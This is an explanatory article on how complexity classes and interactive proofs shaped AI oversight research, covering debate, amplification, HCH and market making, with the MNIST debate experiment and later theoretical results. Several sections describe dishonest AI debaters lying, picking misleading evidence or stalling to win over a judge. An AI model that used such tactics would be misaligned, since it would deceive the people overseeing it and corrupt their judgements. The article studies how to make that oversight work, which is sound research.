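# How complexity theory shaped AI alignment research, and how its predictions fared

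## Complexity classes, interactive proofs and the problem of supervising stronger AI

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and communication it takes to solve a problem. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people intend. In 2018 alignment researchers began to use complexity theory to study how a person can supervise an AI system whose work they could not have done themselves and may not be able to check. Most of the ideas they borrowed date from the 1970s and 1980s, and a few definitions are enough to follow them.

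### The oversight problem

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour with rewards. The system gives an answer, a supervisor scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The supervisor may be a person, or a model trained to predict that person's scores. Either way, the reward tracks approval, which matches quality as long as the supervisor can tell good work from bad. When a flaw is too subtle for the supervisor to notice, training reinforces it along with the rest of the answer.

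In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) graded tasks by how much help a person can give. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and the system can learn these by imitation. They can't perform other tasks but can judge the results. For example, people can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, even though they can't steer it through one joint by joint. With even harder tasks, a person can neither produce the answer nor recognise a good one, even with an explanation. Irving and colleagues add that developers have to get a system's incentives right during training, because they are difficult to repair afterwards.

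Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in October 2026. *Open No More* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's overnight release of 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. Bill Gasarch writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that even experts found most of the papers hard to read. Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers could trust the argument without following it. As Gasarch points out, someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement is the intended theorem, but that takes much less work than reading the proof. This kind of check isn't available for a business plan or a safety assessment, because neither has a Lean version.

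Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. In complexity theory terms, a powerful, untrusted prover argues for a claim, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. How well the verifier can judge the claim depends on the kind of problem, and complexity theorists sort problems into classes.

### From P to NEXP

The classes contain yes-or-no questions, and theorists measure the computing resources needed to answer one against the size of its input, *n*, which might be the number of towns on a map or people in a network. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant multiple of some fixed power of *n*. In exponential time, the steps multiply each time *n* grows by one. For *n* = 300, *n*³ is 27 million, which a laptop gets through in a moment, while 2ⁿ has 91 digits. Theorists therefore use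 "polynomial" as a stand-in for "feasible", though a rough one, since *n*¹⁰⁰ is polynomial too.

P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether a road map contains a route shorter than 500 kilometres between two towns, a question that navigation software routinely answers.

NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time algorithm can check, given the right evidence. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But if someone hands over a list of names, called a witness, the employee can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Every problem in P is also in NP, because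 the checker can solve the problem itself and ignore the witness. NP requires checkable evidence only for "yes" answers, and if no such group of friends exists, there is no obvious short proof of that.

Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to the Facebook one, including colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Irving and colleagues compared P to the tasks a person can demonstrate and NP to the tasks a person can only judge.

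A witness is not enough to settle some questions, such as whether a hospital has a rota that keeps every ward covered whichever tenth of its nurses falls ill. Seeing the rota does not settle this, because with 200 nurses there are more than 10²⁷ possible sets of absentees. The question has the form "there exists a rota such that for all absences, the wards have cover". Irving and colleagues write H for the polynomial-time check that stands in for the human, and *q* for the question. A problem in P is then H(*q*), a problem in NP is ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), and the rota problem is ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". If the managers may reshuffle the remaining nurses after each set of absences, the question gains another ∃ and moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy is the collection of all such levels, each with a fixed number of alternations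 between ∃ and ∀.

If the number of alternations may grow with the input, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, where the question is whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on to the end of the game. An algorithm can explore the possible games one line at a time, recording who wins and erasing the rest before trying the next line. It may run for an exponential time, but it only has to store the current line and a few intermediate results. An algorithm can count the primes below an enormous number in the same way, by testing each candidate in turn and keeping only the total.

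NEXP, the largest class that matters here, contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in exponential time, given a witness that may be exponentially long. Suppose a builder wants to know whether a few kinds of patterned tile, whose edges must match, can cover a square floor whose side length, measured in tiles, is a 50-digit number. The question takes only a few lines to write down, but the witness is a floor plan with at least 10⁹⁸ entries.

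### The separations are assumptions

P, NP, the polynomial hierarchy, PSPACE and NEXP form a chain in which each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that NP is smaller than NEXP, but they have not proved that any two neighbouring classes in the chain differ.

P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that the two differ, because otherwise some algorithm could find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, but does not expect to see a proof "by man or machine". P versus PSPACE is also open, which is more embarrassing because P ≠ PSPACE is the weaker claim. PSPACE contains NP, so a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

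Irving and colleagues proposed an alignment method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. It was meant to let a polynomial-time judge reach answers to problems in PSPACE. If P equalled PSPACE, the judge could in principle find all those answers alone. The theorems about debate would still be true, but the debaters would add nothing of substance.

Two results from late 2026 bear on how safe the assumption is. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Many other hardness results depended on it. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a certain kind of formula. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* > 0. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*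 (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. This refutes the hypothesis but comes nowhere near threatening P ≠ NP. Even subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require an exponent that grows more slowly than every fixed power of *n*, including √*n* and the tenth root of *n*.

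In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the other result, VP ≠ VNP, which points the opposite way. It is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. But Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the refutation, 95% after it, and 96% after VP ≠ VNP. So the assumption behind the alignment analogy looks sound to the people best placed to judge, though a related assumption has just failed.

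Even a proof of whether P equals NP would leave some uncertainty about which problems can be solved in practice. Computational Complexity points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with software that does well on the cases people care about. The classes describe how the resources needed for the worst cases grow with input size, whereas a human supervisor has a fixed number of hours to work on particular questions.

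### Interactive proofs

An NP witness is a proof in a single message. The prover hands over the list of 300 names and the verifier checks it. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, studied proofs in which the verifier may also ask questions and toss coins. In an interactive proof, the verifier has polynomial time, the prover has unlimited computing power, and they exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol must satisfy completeness, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

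A standard illustration involves two balls and a colour-blind verifier. The prover claims that one ball is red and the other green, but they are otherwise identical, so the verifier can't tell them apart. The verifier holds up one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, secretly tosses a coin, and swaps the balls only if it lands heads. The verifier then shows the balls again and asks the prover whether they were swapped.

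If the colours differ, the prover can see the answer and is right every time, so the protocol is complete. If the balls are the same colour, nothing the prover can see depends on the coin, and any answer is right with probability 1/2. A cheating prover survives ten rounds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, and twenty rounds with probability below one in a million. The verifier can repeat the test until the chance of error is as small as they like, which gives them good reason to believe that the colours differ even though they cannot see the difference.

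The trick depends on hiding the coin from the prover. A prover who could see it would answer correctly whether or not the colours differed, although Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that a verifier can always replace a protocol that uses secret coins with one that uses public coins and only two more rounds. Soundness does not ensure that a prover cooperates. A prover who can tell red from green can still answer at random, and the verifier will then reject a true claim. The definition covers what an honest prover could achieve but not the prover's motive, which in the alignment proposals has to come from the reward.

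The same protocol, with large networks in place of balls, can prove that two networks have different shapes. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the shapes differ, a powerful prover can tell, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess. This conversation works for any two networks with different shapes, whereas no known kind of short written proof does.

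Babai showed that a larger fixed number of rounds gains nothing over a single question and answer, which suggested that longer conversations would add little. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, then proved that IP equals PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs when the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the input. It was clearly no larger than PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out the best prover's replies, but it was surprising that IP is that large. The result means that a verifier with modest resources and random coin flips can check a single untrusted prover's claim about who wins a game of turn-limited Go, even though the full reason may be a tree of possible games too big for anyone to write down. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that with two provers who cannot communicate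 with each other, the verifier can check answers to any problem in NEXP.

### Oracles

An oracle is a black box that an algorithm can query but cannot look inside. Each query counts as one step, however hard the question would be to answer by other means. A theorist who wants to know how much a result depends on the inner workings of computation can give every party access to the same oracle and check whether the result still holds. If it holds for every possible oracle, the result relativises.

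Oracles help explain why P versus NP is hard. Gasarch recalls that P equals NP under some oracles but not under others, so no argument that relativises can settle the question. P equals NP under an oracle that solves the hardest problems in PSPACE, because a polynomial-time algorithm can query it for the answer to any problem in NP, and having a witness to check no longer helps.

In alignment research the oracle usually stands for human judgement. Developers can ask a person which of two answers is better, but they cannot write that person's judgement as a formula and manipulate it. Fortnow notes that Shamir's proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because it depends on rewriting the computation in algebraic form, which cannot be done with a black-box oracle.

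## The 2018 debate proposal and its PSPACE theorem

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a zero-sum game between two AI systems with a person as judge. Both systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Alice and Bob can be two copies of the same network, which improves by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. A model trained to predict the judge's verdicts can score most of the debates, which saves human time. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

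### One line of argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate over where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

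A full answer would compare every destination on weather, cost and paperwork, and each comparison would have its own objections and replies. The debate follows a single path through this tree of arguments. A debater loses by switching to Hawaii halfway through, or by making one point that the opponent refutes, even if the others are good. These rules are harsh by the standards of human debate, but they let one path represent the whole tree. If Alice knows that Bob will attack her weakest point, her best opening is an answer that has no weak point. Similarly, an amateur watching two Go professionals can't evaluate the moves, but the final score is evidence of who played better.

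In this version of the game, Alice and Bob choose their own answers. They may choose the same one, and neither has the job of fooling the judge.

### The theorem

Irving and colleagues analysed the game by replacing the judge with H, the polynomial-time check from the formulas in the previous section, and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Alice looks for a statement *x* that makes H output "yes", so her turn adds a "there exists" to the formula. Bob looks for a reply *y* that makes H output "no", so his turn adds a "for all", because Alice wins only if H outputs "yes" for every possible reply. Each length of debate corresponds to a complexity class and to a way of training AI systems.

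| Statements | Formula | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round games |
| *n* (fixed) | *n* alternating quantifiers | Level *n* of the hierarchy | *n*-round games |
| Polynomial in the size of *q* | Polynomially many quantifiers | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

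The first row covers tasks a person can demonstrate, and the second covers tasks a person can only judge. An opponent who points out flaws in an answer extends this to tasks where the judge alone would have missed them.

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper concerns the last row. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play produces the right answer, and the length of the debate grows polynomially with the length of the question. The proof is short because it relies mostly on the textbook result that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) with polynomially many quantifiers.

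The rewriting works by repeated halving. An algorithm with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so it either finishes within 2ᵐ steps or loops forever. The claim that it gets from state A to state B within 2ᵐ steps is true exactly when there is a halfway state M such that both halves (A to M and M to B) take at most half as many steps. One ∃ (over M) and one ∀ (over the two halves) therefore cut the number of steps in half. After *m* halvings the claim concerns a single step, which H can check.

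The formula also defines a debate. Alice chooses values for the variables that follow ∃, Bob chooses values for those that follow ∀, and H judges the result. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false, so under optimal play whoever is right wins. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, for the same reason that turn-limited Go can't. Shamir's single prover also reaches PSPACE, but only with a verifier who tosses coins, which a debate judge doesn't need to do.

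### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues use halving to settle how many primes there are below some limit. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her for separate counts for the two halves of the range. Her counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice then has to split that half in turn.

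| Halving | Alice's counts | Range Bob disputes | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 in 51–75, 4 in 76–100 | 51–75 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 in 51–63, 3 in 64–75 | 51–63 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 in 51–57, 2 in 58–63 | 51–57 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 in 51–54, 0 in 55–57 | 51–54 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 in 51–52, 1 in 53–54 | 51–52 | 0 |
| 7 | 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 | 0 |

After seven halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The judge notices that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. If Alice had said 25, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob could not have won.

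The judge has done seven additions and tested one number. For all numbers up to 300 digits, the debate would take about 1,000 halvings, while the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

But the judge's work is easy only because the debaters do the hard part, so Bob has to know which half's count is wrong. If he can't count primes and has to guess, he disputes the correct count with probability 1/2 at each halving. Once he does, Alice can win by telling the truth for the rest of the game. He catches her one time in 128 over seven halvings, and practically never over 1,000.

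Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. They call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They draw the more modest lesson that, in principle, the model's capacity and the developers' ability to train it limit an AI system trained this way, rather than the supervisor's weakness.

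Later theorists have changed the assumptions about the debaters and the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires the honest debaters to run in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, keep the unlimited debaters and ask how many bits the judge has to read. They prove that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input size for any problem debate can efficiently decide. Alice writes out every step of the judge's calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation takes a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob means, and three for its output and two inputs.

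### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. They trained it in advance on pixels picked at random from the digit's strokes, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time.

Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, three each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the debater whose digit received the higher score from the judge won. The researchers assigned these roles because they reasoned that if an honest debater beats every liar, training should push debaters towards honesty. The liar had to commit to a false digit before the first move. The researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the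 image as a loss for the honest debater if any lie won.

With six pixels revealed, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four, the judge classified 48.2% of images correctly from random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2%. In these debates the liar had to commit to a lie in advance. When the liar could instead win with any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

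So a judge who sees very little can benefit from evidence even when an adversary picks half of it. That is encouraging, but far from a result about people. The judge network had no opinions for a dishonest debater to appeal to, and it couldn't lose track of an argument. Debaters could pick misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them. They also had more information than the judge, whereas the theorem concerns debaters who can work out more from the same question. Their moves came from a search program rather than from learning to debate. The program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and consulted the judge network freely, which nobody could do with a human judge. The experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with a single adviser who picks all six.

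People at OpenAI also played an informal version with photographs of cats and dogs. The human debaters could say anything about a photograph that the judge couldn't see, but each could reveal only one pixel. If Alice points out the cat's green eye and Bob says it is a blade of grass, Bob has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. The honest player usually won. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because it is hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot. They give no figures, and an AI system might find it much easier than a person to keep a detailed lie consistent.

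### Five predictions

The paper contains or implies five claims that later experiments could check. Irving and colleagues state some of them explicitly, and the rest follow only if the comparison with complexity classes carries over to people and trained models.

1. Judges do better with two opposed debaters than alone or with one adviser. The comparison with an unaided judge is close to the paper's own hypothesis, that optimal play produces honest information far beyond the judge's abilities. The comparison with one adviser is an inference from the table, in which one agent gets the judge to NP and two get the judge to PSPACE.
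2. Lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues state this as their central claim and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.
3. More rounds add power. This is an inference from the polynomial hierarchy, and even there nobody has proved that each level is larger than the one below.
4. Self-play training finds honest equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone. The authors state this as a hope that depends on prediction 2: both debaters try to be honest at every equilibrium, and ordinary training gets close to one and stays there.
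5. Debate-trained systems are about as capable as unrestricted ones, meaning systems trained without safety measures. This too is a stated hope.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt them. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a liar who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to refute. If the judge still changes sides with each new statement at the end of a debate, extra rounds aren't settling the question. Training could also go in circles. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how, so one of them can win by lying again. Debating may also take up model capacity that could otherwise be used to find the answer.

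The theorem supports prediction 4 least, because it proves only that a winning strategy exists, and training still has to find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. In one of their examples, Alice has two arguments available. The first always leads the judge to the truth, and the second lets Bob decide the verdict. Bob loses every round against perfect play whatever he does, so if he only minimises his worst-case losses, never objecting is an optimal strategy. If he never objects, Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with the false answer and the second argument, and she then has no reason to change. Scoring Bob only against what he could have won fixes this, and the expected number of wrong answers drops to at most 1.5, however long training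 lasts.

Lechner and colleagues construct another case, in which this scoring doesn't solve the problem. Opposed debaters scored this way can still get half of all questions wrong, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. Errors by the judge can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. For some tasks that cooperating debaters can learn with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of mistakes need not grow much faster than *k* itself. These are constructed worst cases, so they show that training by debate can fail, but not how often it would.

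### When the truth wins on paper

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) were the first to test prediction 2 mathematically. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always ends with the true answer, and measure its error by how far the winning answer is from the truth.

Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate, modelled on the MNIST game. The world is a list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater makes *N* statements, each revealing one feature. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it ignores the fact that the debaters choose which features to reveal. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

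If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the honest debater wins, because they can reveal all of them without help. With one more feature, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its bolts are sound, each debater has ten turns, and the judge assumes that any bolt they haven't seen is almost certainly faulty. Even if all eleven are sound, the honest debater can show only ten. The opponent talks about the paint instead of showing the last bolt, and the judge declares the bridge unsafe.

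Other questions keep the judge undecided or changing sides. If the question is whether an odd number of lights are on in a building, and each light is as likely to be on as off, the judge learns nothing about the answer until the last light is shown. Optimal debaters then both answer 1/2, unless one of them has enough turns to show every light. If the judge expects nearly all the lights to be off and they are all on, each new light reverses a confident verdict. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, as with the passport and the expedited service. The honest debater has to use a turn to give the solution, and Kovařík and Carey show how to build questions where one such objection takes many turns to answer.

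"AI safety via debate" also shows that when optimal debaters give different answers, the one who argues second gains an advantage proportional to the distance between the answers. So if swapping the speaking order changes the result much, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. The MNIST results fit this, since order mattered more against an uncommitted liar, who also beat the honest debater more often. With six pixels, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time going second and 87.4% going first against a committed liar, compared with 81.5% and 67.4% against an uncommitted one.

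Debate favors the truth much more on some questions than on others. When the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up, and each debater does best to present the strongest first. Anyone watching can then limit how far the remaining arguments could move the judge, and stop early if the losing side can't catch up. The truth may still lose if it rests on many weak points that nobody had time to make. Debate also works well when each feature of a question matters at most half as much as the one before. Even if a statement reveals only one binary digit of a feature, 25 rounds reduce the error to at most 1/32 of the largest difference the features could make.

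Feature debate leaves out much of what made the 2018 game powerful. The debaters can't lie about features, so the model covers misleading selection but not lying. They also can't make claims about many features at once, which Kovařík and Carey consider critical to whether debate works. With 1,024 lights, a debater in their model needs 1,024 turns. If Alice could instead state how many lights are on in each half of the building, as she does with the primes, ten halvings would narrow the dispute to a single light. The bridge would be even easier, because the honest debater could claim that all eleven bolts are sound and challenge the opponent to name a faulty one. If the opponent couldn't, that would be good evidence for the claim, provided the opponent would have found a faulty bolt if there were one.

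## Amplification and the ranking of alignment proposals by complexity class

Debate follows one path through a tree of arguments. Amplification, which OpenAI researchers published later in 2018, works through the whole tree, with a person and many copies of a model each handling a small piece of the question. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger ranked both methods and several others by the complexity class each could reach.

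### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person's snap judgement may be far from the best answer, and waiting to see how the system performs would take ten years. Amplification has five steps:

1. Split: a person, H, breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each.
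2. Delegate: H gives each smaller question to a separate copy of the model, X.
3. Combine: H reads the answers and uses them to answer the original question.
4. Imitate: the developers train X to give H's final answer directly.
5. Repeat: H starts again with the improved X as the assistant.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions they could answer alone. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those next. To save H's time, a second model learns how H splits questions and combines answers, then produces X's training data. The finished X answers without splitting questions, and may work completely differently from the tree that trained it.

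This process has no external definition of a right answer. H decides how to weigh cost against usefulness, and X has to learn those value judgements along with the facts. The method assumes that H working with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even a 10% improvement would give X something to learn from.

### A tree of people

If training worked perfectly, after one round X would answer as H does alone, after two rounds as H does with help from copies of H, and so on. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) calls the limit of this process HCH, an imaginary tree in which H can consult copies of H, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano considered it the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment".

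A commenter asked what such a tree could do with ten levels, if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree could start without calculus and work out general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether hard thinking can be divided into one-day pieces.

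Complexity theory gives a firmer answer if H can be any polynomial-time algorithm. Suppose the question is whether a formula of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* … is true, where each variable is either true or false. H asks one copy whether the rest of the formula holds when *x* is true, and another whether it holds when *x* is false. Because *x* follows a "there exists", H answers yes if either copy does. The copies split their questions over *y* in the same way, but because *y* follows a "for all", each answers yes only if both of the copies it asks do. Once every variable has a value, a copy checks the formula directly.

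With 100 variables, the tree has 100 levels and about 10³⁰ copies at the bottom, but nobody reads more than one formula and two answers. Every problem in PSPACE has a formula like this with polynomially many variables, so a tree of polynomial depth reaches PSPACE. It can't go further because an algorithm can explore the tree one path at a time in polynomial space, and the same is true of debate.

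The definition of HCH can fail to determine a unique answer, which is less of a problem for debate. If H passes every question on unchanged, each copy of H repeats the next copy's answer, so any answer fits the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition may then have bad solutions and that designers would have to do extra work to rule them out.

### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in the role of H. In one, X is given a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 64 and must find the number reached by starting at, say, 7 and following the list for 40 steps. The program queries X for where 20 steps lead, then for where 20 more lead from there. Repeated halving reduces the problem to single look-ups, which the program can make itself. The other puzzles involved chains of definitions, sums over a table, shortest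 routes through a network, and finding the label of a point's cluster.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as the same kind of network trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the results, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because an answer at one level depends on several answers from the level below, but the errors didn't accumulate enough to stop X from learning.

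So a model can learn to answer hard questions by starting with easy ones, without ever seeing a correct answer to the hard ones. But these puzzles all had a known way to split them, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### The catalogue

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) applied the method behind the 2018 debate theorem to other proposals. H is again a polynomial-time algorithm, now able to query the model as an oracle, and training and models have no limits on their power. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, H has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly, even if H can't check the answers. A model is optimal if no other model would score better in training, given that strategy.

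The ranking, after a correction that Hubinger made within a week, was:

| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable in polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification (two forms), recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
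| R | Solvable by some algorithm that always finishes | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

The two forms of amplification differ in how the model X learns. In imitative amplification, as Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it, X copies the answers that the human H gives with X's help. In approval-based amplification, H uses X's help to score X's answers. Recursive reward modelling trains models to help people evaluate other models, and cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. All the ranks are lower bounds, so a better proof could move a proposal to a higher complexity class.

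### Why amplification reaches EXP

Hubinger first placed amplification at PSPACE. In the original proof, H simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Each copy of H carries out one step and passes the whole tape to the next copy. Because H runs in polynomial time, it can only read a tape of polynomial length.

A commenter noticed that nobody needs to see the whole tape. Picture the machine's run as a grid with a row for every moment and a column for every cell. Each entry records the symbol in that cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's internal state. An entry then depends only on three entries in the row before: the one directly above it and that entry's two neighbours. H can therefore use this strategy:

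- For the original question, ask for the cell that holds the verdict at the final moment.
- For cell 17 at time 1,000,000, ask three copies about cells 16, 17 and 18 at time 999,999, and apply the machine's rule to their answers.
- For any cell at time 0, read the answer off the original question.

Suppose the run lasts 2³⁰⁰ steps. The time and the cell number in each question have at most about 91 digits, which H can handle easily. Every answer about time 0 is right, and if every answer about one moment is right, so is every answer about the next. So only a model that gets the whole grid right is consistent with the strategy. The same argument works for any problem in EXP. The tree of questions here is up to 2³⁰⁰ levels deep, so the limit on trees of polynomial depth doesn't apply. Debate stays at PSPACE because its number of turns is polynomial.

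Pointers remove the remaining limit. A pointer is a short label for a text of any length. The text may contain further pointers, and H opens only the parts they need. Hubinger calls the tree strong HCH if it has pointers and weak HCH if it doesn't. In strong HCH, each copy of H can carry out one step of a Turing machine by changing one cell of the tape and passing on a pointer to the tape, however long it has become. The machine can use any amount of time and memory as long as it eventually stops, and the problems solvable by such machines make up R.

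### Market making

Hubinger's own proposal, market making, also reaches R if it uses pointers. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model, M, predicts what H will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, Adv, then gives H an argument meant to move H's opinion as far as possible from M's prediction. These steps repeat until M's predictions stop changing, which means that no argument Adv can find would change H's mind. The developers then keep M and discard Adv. M's prediction works like the price in a prediction market, and Adv works like a trader who profits by moving it.

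Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,000 numbers. A debate can narrow the dispute to a single number by halving the list about ten times. A commenter pointed out that in market making, H has to work out the answer from the arguments shown, which would take roughly 1,000 arguments. In the complexity analogy, that puts market making at NP.

Hubinger's solution was to let Adv cite M's other predictions. Adv might cite M's predictions of 4,210 for the first half of the list and 3,905 for the second half, which give a total of 8,115. H checks only that last addition. If M is right about shorter lists, H will accept only the correct total, so Adv can shift M's prediction unless M predicts that total from the start. M is right about lists of one number because H can check those directly, so by induction it is right about lists of any length. M plays the same role here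 as the copies in HCH, and Hubinger extended the argument to EXP, or to R with pointers.

The induction works only if each question rests on smaller ones. Otherwise, Adv could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by citing M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. The same thing can happen in HCH, where one copy turns 100 + 100 into 2 × 100, the next turns it back, and the last runs out of time and answers 150. In a debate the whole argument is visible, so an opponent can at least point out a short circular argument. It is easy to insist on smaller questions in arithmetic, but much less clear what a smaller version of a policy question would be.

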